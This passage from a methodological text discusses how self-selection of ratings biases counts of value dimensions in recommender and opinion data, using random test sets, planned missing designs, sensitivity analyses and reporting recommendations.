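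These figures also help to judge how likely selection is to add dimensions. As an earlier section showed, selection adds no dimension if the noise is normal and the chance of observing a rating grows by the same factor with each star. Here the factor is fairly steady from two stars to five, between 2.3 and 3.6 per star, but it is only 0.8 from one star to two. Selection on this service would therefore distort the low end of the scale most. However, the estimates pool all users and songs, so the factor could vary more within particular groups.

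### What changed between the two test sets

Marlin and colleagues then trained models on self-selected ratings and tested them on random ones. The models sort users into types with different tastes, and the researchers tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 types. With one type, songs differ in popularity but users all have the same taste, so there are no value dimensions. With ten types, tastes can differ along at most nine dimensions.

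| Treatment of selection | Number of types with the lowest error | Average error on random songs, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 | 1.21 |
| Modelled, using the estimated chances above | 10 | 0.71 |

Adding types without correcting for selection improved the fit to the training ratings but made predictions for random songs slightly worse. With the correction, the largest model did best. An analyst who ignored selection and tested on random songs would have concluded that differences in taste could not be predicted.

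This is the most direct evidence here that a correction can change the count, but it is weak evidence for any particular number, because ten was the largest value they tried and they counted types rather than axes. In a follow-up on 250,000 self-selected and 54,000 random ratings, Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, found that using 1, 5, 10 or 20 types, or the same numbers of axes, made little difference to the error. They attribute this to the small size of the data set.

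The follow-up shows more clearly how the choice of test set can mislead. The model that ignored selection predicted ratings significantly better than the two models that included it when tested on songs users had chosen, but worse when tested on random songs. Someone with only ratings of user-chosen songs would therefore have rejected the better models of the complete matrix, and cross-validation would not have revealed the mistake.

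The random ratings were also needed to learn how selection worked. When Marlin and colleagues estimated the recording chances while fitting the model to the self-selected ratings, the fitted model treated nearly all the missing ratings as twos. Its error was still lower than when selection was ignored, but it was far above 0.71, even when the fitting started from strong prior information. About 4,000 random ratings from 400 people were enough to correct a model of 10,000 people.

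Randomizing the songs does not correct for who is in the sample. Participants joined by clicking a link, and most of the analysis covers those who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs. A dimension on which these people differ less from one another than other listeners do would still be hard to find.

### How many random ratings a weak dimension needs

The number depends on whether the random ratings have to reveal the dimension or only test it. To reveal it without help from other data, n people judging m statements must together give roughly

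√(nm) × (average squared rating) / (variance of the dimension)

ratings, with ratings measured from their average. This is the detection threshold for zero-filled tables in another form. In the running example, the average squared rating is 1.33 and the weak dimension has a variance of 0.03 per cell.

| People | Statements | Random ratings needed | Ratings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44,000 | 44 |
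| 1,000 | 100 | 14,000 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 6,000 | 31 |

At these numbers the dimension is only just detectable, so researchers should plan for about twice as many. In the square design, the estimated positions then correlate at about 0.87 with the true ones. The easiest change is to use fewer statements. An analyst with 20,000 ratings can't find the weak dimension if the ratings are spread over 1,000 statements, but probably can if they cover a random 100.

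Testing a dimension that an analyst has already estimated from other data takes far fewer ratings. If adding the dimension lowers the squared error by Δ and the noise variance is 1, the difference between the squared errors with and without it on one rating has a standard deviation of about 2√Δ. The test therefore needs about 36/Δ ratings for the gain to be three times its standard error. If everyone's position on the weak dimension were known exactly, Δ would be 0.03 and 1,200 ratings would be enough. If errors in the positions halved the gain, the test would need 2,400.

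On Community Notes, the second axis removed about 11% of the remaining squared error. If it did equally well on notes assigned at random, about 320 ratings could confirm it. The third axis removed only about 0.5%, and confirming that would take about 7,400 ratings. Both counts are optimistic because ratings of the same note or by the same person are not fully independent, but they are still tiny compared with the 212.9 million ratings in the main fit. A failed test would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the axis is false or that self-selected ratings placed people on it badly.

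### Planned missing designs

Researchers who collect their own data can decide in advance which cells to leave empty. In a planned missing design, each person rates every statement in a randomly assigned subset. The observation probabilities are then known, so the weights don't have to be estimated, and a person's reaction to a statement can't affect whether their rating enters the data. Studies of AI responses could do this by giving each participant a random sample from a common pool of responses. In PRISM, by contrast, participants rated responses to their own prompts.

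The way statements are grouped affects how many people judge each pair. Suppose 1,000 people each judge 20 of 100 statements. If the software draws 20 statements separately for each person, about 38 people judge any given pair. If it instead sorts the statements into ten fixed blocks of ten and gives each person two blocks, 200 people judge each pair within a block, but only about 22 judge each pair from different blocks. If blocks follow topics, the design collects the least evidence on whether views on one topic go with views on another, which the analyst needs to tell one shared axis from two separate ones. Drawing statements individually or mixing topics within blocks avoids this problem.

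Designers can also sample some statements more often than others. If they suspect that people usually avoid religious statements, they can oversample those statements and give their ratings less weight in the analysis. Moderate differences in sampling probability reduce precision only slightly.

These advantages are lost if participants skip assigned statements or leave early because of what they are reading, since the observed answers are then selected again. A researcher should report how many assigned judgements are missing for each statement. Short sets can reduce the problem, as can a "no opinion" button, which at least records that the person saw the statement. An existing platform could get a test set by mixing one or two randomly drawn statements into what each user sees, without changing the rest of the service.

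### When randomisation is impossible

Nobody can go back and assign bills to past legislatures. Without random data, the ratings can't determine how strongly people's reactions affected what they recorded. Matei and Ranalli, in *Computing response propensities using latent trait models*, show the difficulty for surveys. They start from a model in which the chance of answering a question is

1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁θ + β₂y))),

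where y is the answer the person would give and θ is a hidden trait that makes them more or less willing to respond. The analyst sees y only for people who answered, so β₂ can't be estimated. Matei and Ranalli drop y from the formula and estimate θ from which questions each person answers. That captures selection on a standing trait, but it assumes that the particular answer has no further effect.

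A sensitivity analysis keeps such a term and asks how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst has found two dimensions and wants to know whether selection could have created one of them:

1. Fit a model with one dimension.
2. Use it to simulate complete ratings, including noise.
3. Delete ratings according to a rule that depends on the simulated reaction, and keep roughly the real number of ratings per person and per item.
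4. Count dimensions in what remains, using the same method as for the real data.
5. Strengthen the rule until the count reaches two, and report the strength at which this happens.

Readers can then judge whether selection that strong is plausible. In the Yahoo data, five-star ratings were about 20 times as likely to be recorded as two-star ones, which provides a benchmark. The shape of the selection rule matters as much as its strength, because a rule that multiplies the chance of recording a rating by the same factor for every extra point in the rating adds no dimensions, so its results will always look reassuring. The analyst should also include a rule under which people record strong reactions and withhold mild ones.

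To check for hidden dimensions, the analyst can add an artificial dimension to the simulated ratings, confine it to items that people rarely judge, and increase its variance until the method detects it. In the earlier example, people judge 30% of the statements a tenth as often as the rest. With 20,000 ratings in total, a dimension confined to those statements would need a variance of at least two thirds of the noise variance to be detectable, compared with about a tenth if the ratings were evenly spread. An analyst who finds only one dimension in such data therefore can't rule out others with substantial variance among the rarely judged statements.

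### Reporting a count

Anyone who publishes a number of value dimensions can make it much easier to interpret by taking these steps:

1. Say whether the number estimates the rank, the detectable dimensions or the predictive dimensions, and whether the model removed average effects of both people and items.
2. Describe who decided which items each person judged, and give the share of cells observed and the spread of ratings per person and per item. Name any groups of cells that could never have been observed.
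3. Show the held-out error for every number of dimensions from zero upwards, with standard errors for the differences. If estimated observation probabilities are available, show the weighted errors too, along with the largest weights.
4. State the weakest dimension that the data could have revealed.
5. Test the chosen model and its nearest rivals on randomly assigned items, or say that no such ratings exist.
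6. Without random ratings, report how strong selection would have to be to create the last dimension, and how large a dimension could remain hidden among rarely judged items.

For the running example, such a report could be this short: "Cross-validation on 20,000 ratings by 1,000 people found one predictive dimension of disagreement. We assigned statements at random, and everyone answered. With these data, we could not detect a dimension whose variance was less than about 7% of the noise variance."
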